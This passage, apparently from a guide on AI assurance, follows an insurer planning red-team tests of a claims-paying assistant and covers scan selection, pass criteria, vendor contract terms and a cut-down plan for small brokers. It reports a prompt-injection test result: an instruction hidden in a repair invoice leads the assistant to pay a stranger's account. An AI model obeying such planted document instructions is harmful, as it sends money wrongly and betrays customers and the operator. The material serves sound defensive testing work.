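The insurer starts with CSET's questions for choosing a tool:

- **Can the tool reach the system?** The scan can send chat messages, but it can't upload an invoice or see a payment.
- **Does it imitate the relevant attackers?** It covers dangerous and offensive requests well but has nothing on insurance fraud.
- **Will testers need to adapt their inputs?** Fraudsters would, but the scan's prompts are fixed.
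- **Could it expose private data?** It runs on the vendor's servers, so the insurer would have to use invented claims.
- **Can the testers use it?** Yes, because it has a simple web page.
- **Does it provide the right information?** It gives a success rate, and the vendor will supply full logs on request.
- **Does anyone maintain it?** The vendor adds new attacks every month.

The 10,000 prompts are 400 templates in 25 versions each. If the results for versions of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. A scan that found no failures would then put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the failure rate, rather than 0.03%, and neither limit would apply to attacks hidden in documents.

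The insurer buys one scan and declines the annual subscription. It will use the scan for screening, as NAAIMES suggests for automated evaluations in general. NAAIMES also warns that automation can push evaluators toward measuring whatever software can score easily. Software can easily score a reply for rudeness, but it is much harder for it to detect that a customer received £450 instead of the £300 they were owed.

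#### Allocating the days

| Work | Days | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview claims staff, write the threat model and set the pass criteria | 3 | In-house |
| Build a closed test copy with invented claims and a dummy payment system, and plant three flaws in a second copy | 5 | In-house |
| Send forged payment requests directly to the payment controls, and try to open other customers' documents | 4 | In-house |
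| Connect the vendor's scan and read its results | 2 | Bought scan, in-house reading |
| Attack through uploaded documents, in six two-day campaigns | 12 | Three in-house fraud investigators and three hired security testers |
| Run 200 old claims through the assistant and mark the decisions | 4 | In-house |
| Label responses to check the scan's judge | 3 | In-house |
| Retest after repairs | 2 | In-house |
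| Replay a sample of attacks and run two new two-day campaigns | 5 | An outside evaluator that sells neither the scan nor the assistant |

The document attacks get the most time because they imitate the most likely fraud and the scan doesn't cover them. The insurer relies on the vendor to explain how the scan works and to suggest attacks, but not to say how often the assistant fails. The insurer asks its own lawyers about its legal duties.

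#### Setting the pass criteria

The insurer sets its criteria before testing so that nobody can relax them after seeing the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) suggests two kinds of threshold. One is a list of failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. The other is a comparison with an earlier version, a similar system or human performance. The insurer uses both:

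- The assistant must never pay a stranger, pay more than £500, pay a claim that the documents don't support, or reveal another customer's documents. One confirmed case stops the launch until engineers have fixed the problem and testers have tried again.
- The payment controls must reject all 60 forged requests.
- The assistant may make at most eight mistakes on the 200 old claims, which is how many the claims handlers made.
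- The six campaign testers must find at least two of the three planted flaws between them. Otherwise, the insurer won't count a clean result from their campaigns.

OWASP's guide also affects how the insurer runs its tests. Engineers bypass the model when they send the forged requests, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions won't reliably stop prompt injection. Testers upload their documents through the page customers use and first check that the hidden text reaches the model. If the file reader deleted the text, they might wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the attack.

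#### Reaching a decision

The scan's judge counts 90 successes, of which staff confirm 20, all rude or irrelevant replies. The assistant makes seven mistakes on the old claims, and the campaign testers find two of the planted flaws, so it meets both of those criteria.

However, the payment controls accept three of the 60 forged requests. Each names a real claim but a stranger's bank account, which the controls don't check. One of the hired testers then hides an instruction in a repair invoice and gets the assistant to make this kind of payment. An insurer that had relied on the scan would have launched the assistant with this flaw.

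Engineers make the controls compare each account with the policy record and send any change of account to a staff member. In the retest, the controls reject all 60 forged requests. The invoice still fools the assistant in 3 of 20 runs, but no money is paid out. The outside evaluator replays the attack and runs two campaigns of its own, but gets no forbidden payment.

Two clean campaigns are only weak evidence of safety, so the insurer assumes that somebody will eventually trick the assistant and limits the potential loss. At launch, it caps automatic payments at £500 each and £20,000 a day in total, and staff approve everything else. Its report states that nobody tested non-English documents. After any change to the model, the insurer will repeat the forged requests and the document attacks.

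### Contract terms

The insurer can check the scan only if the vendor provides enough detail. The Canadian AI safety institute's list of what evaluators should report, published by ISED, is a good basis for a contract.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Purpose | State which attackers and failures the scan covers, and which it doesn't |
| Configuration | Test the version the insurer plans to launch, with the same instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and record every setting |
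| Attempts | Report the number of templates, prompts, responses per prompt and successes as whole numbers |
| Judge validation | Provide the judge's model and instructions, and its error rates on responses from this assistant that people have labelled |
| Logs | Hand over every prompt, response and tool call in a form that lets others replay the test, then delete its own copy after 90 days |
| Uncertainty | Give a 95% interval that allows for similarities between prompts |
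| Conflicts of interest | Disclose any financial tie to the model's developer, and any product it sells to fix the problems it finds |
| Payment | Charge the same fee whatever the scan finds |

The payment term and the 90-day limit aren't on the Canadian list. The insurer adds the first so that the vendor doesn't profit from a particular result, and the second to limit how long the vendor holds its data.

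A vendor may object that full disclosure would help criminals. ISED suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The insurer needs complete transcripts to repair its system, a government institute might receive sensitive findings under suitable controls, and the public could get a summary without the attacks. If the vendor refuses to disclose its judge's instructions, the insurer can accept the raw responses and score them with its own judge. Using a different judge could change the result considerably, as Erez and colleagues showed with Garak.

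### What Carnegie Mellon's trials found

Attacking the assistant won't reveal whether the insurer should have built it, or who is responsible when it pays the wrong person. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a framework for outsiders to examine these questions. Assessors identify who was responsible for each stage of a project, interview them using prepared questions and collect records such as data and code. They then grade the team's working methods and the results separately, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommend improvements.

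The researchers tried the framework on two systems and interviewed 11 people. One system, which labelled business documents at a large private firm, had already been retired. Interviewees said the firm's leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The other system was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. A staff member who used it couldn't get concrete information about its effects. Attack prompts would not have exposed the lack of demand for the first system or the lack of information about the second system's effects.

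These trials show that structured interviews can uncover problems, but not that the framework makes AI systems better. The researchers assessed both systems themselves and used the first one to develop their grading scale. They didn't collect data, performance results or documentation from either project, so they barely tested the part of the framework that grades results. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but had seen only a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

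For the insurer, this is enough to justify a few interviews during the three planning days, but not the cost of a full assessment.

### A version for small organisations

Several of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed worried about the time and money that outside assessment would take. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. Even the insurer's plan takes 40 tester-days, or eight weeks of one person's work. An insurance broker with eight employees can't spare that for an assistant that pays small claims.

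Some of the work can shrink without losing much. Kim and colleagues' participants suggested asking fewer questions and replacing some interviews with emails. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends starting with a small, focused sample of test cases. The broker could do the following in five days:

1. Spend half a day writing down the three worst things the assistant could do, and which test results would stop the launch.
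2. Spend half a day removing any powers the assistant doesn't need, and limiting the rest with ordinary code.
3. Spend a day trying to get past those limits without going through the model. The software supplier could do this while someone from the broker watches.
4. Have someone who didn't build the assistant spend two days attacking it through real documents, repeating each promising attack ten times.
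5. Spend a day reading every apparent success and a sample of the failures, fixing what went wrong, and retesting. Record the configuration and whatever nobody tested.

This version leaves out the paid scan, the old claims and the outside evaluator, so the broker can't quote a failure rate or claim its assistant is safer than a rival's. It can still show that it looked for the worst failures and fixed the ones it found. If several brokers use the same assistant, they could share the cost of an outside evaluator or test each other's copies.

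Limiting the assistant's powers is the most valuable step because it reduces the damage even from attacks nobody thought to test. A broker that can't spare five days could have a person approve every payment instead, but OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or a long run of requests leads people to approve payments they should have stopped.
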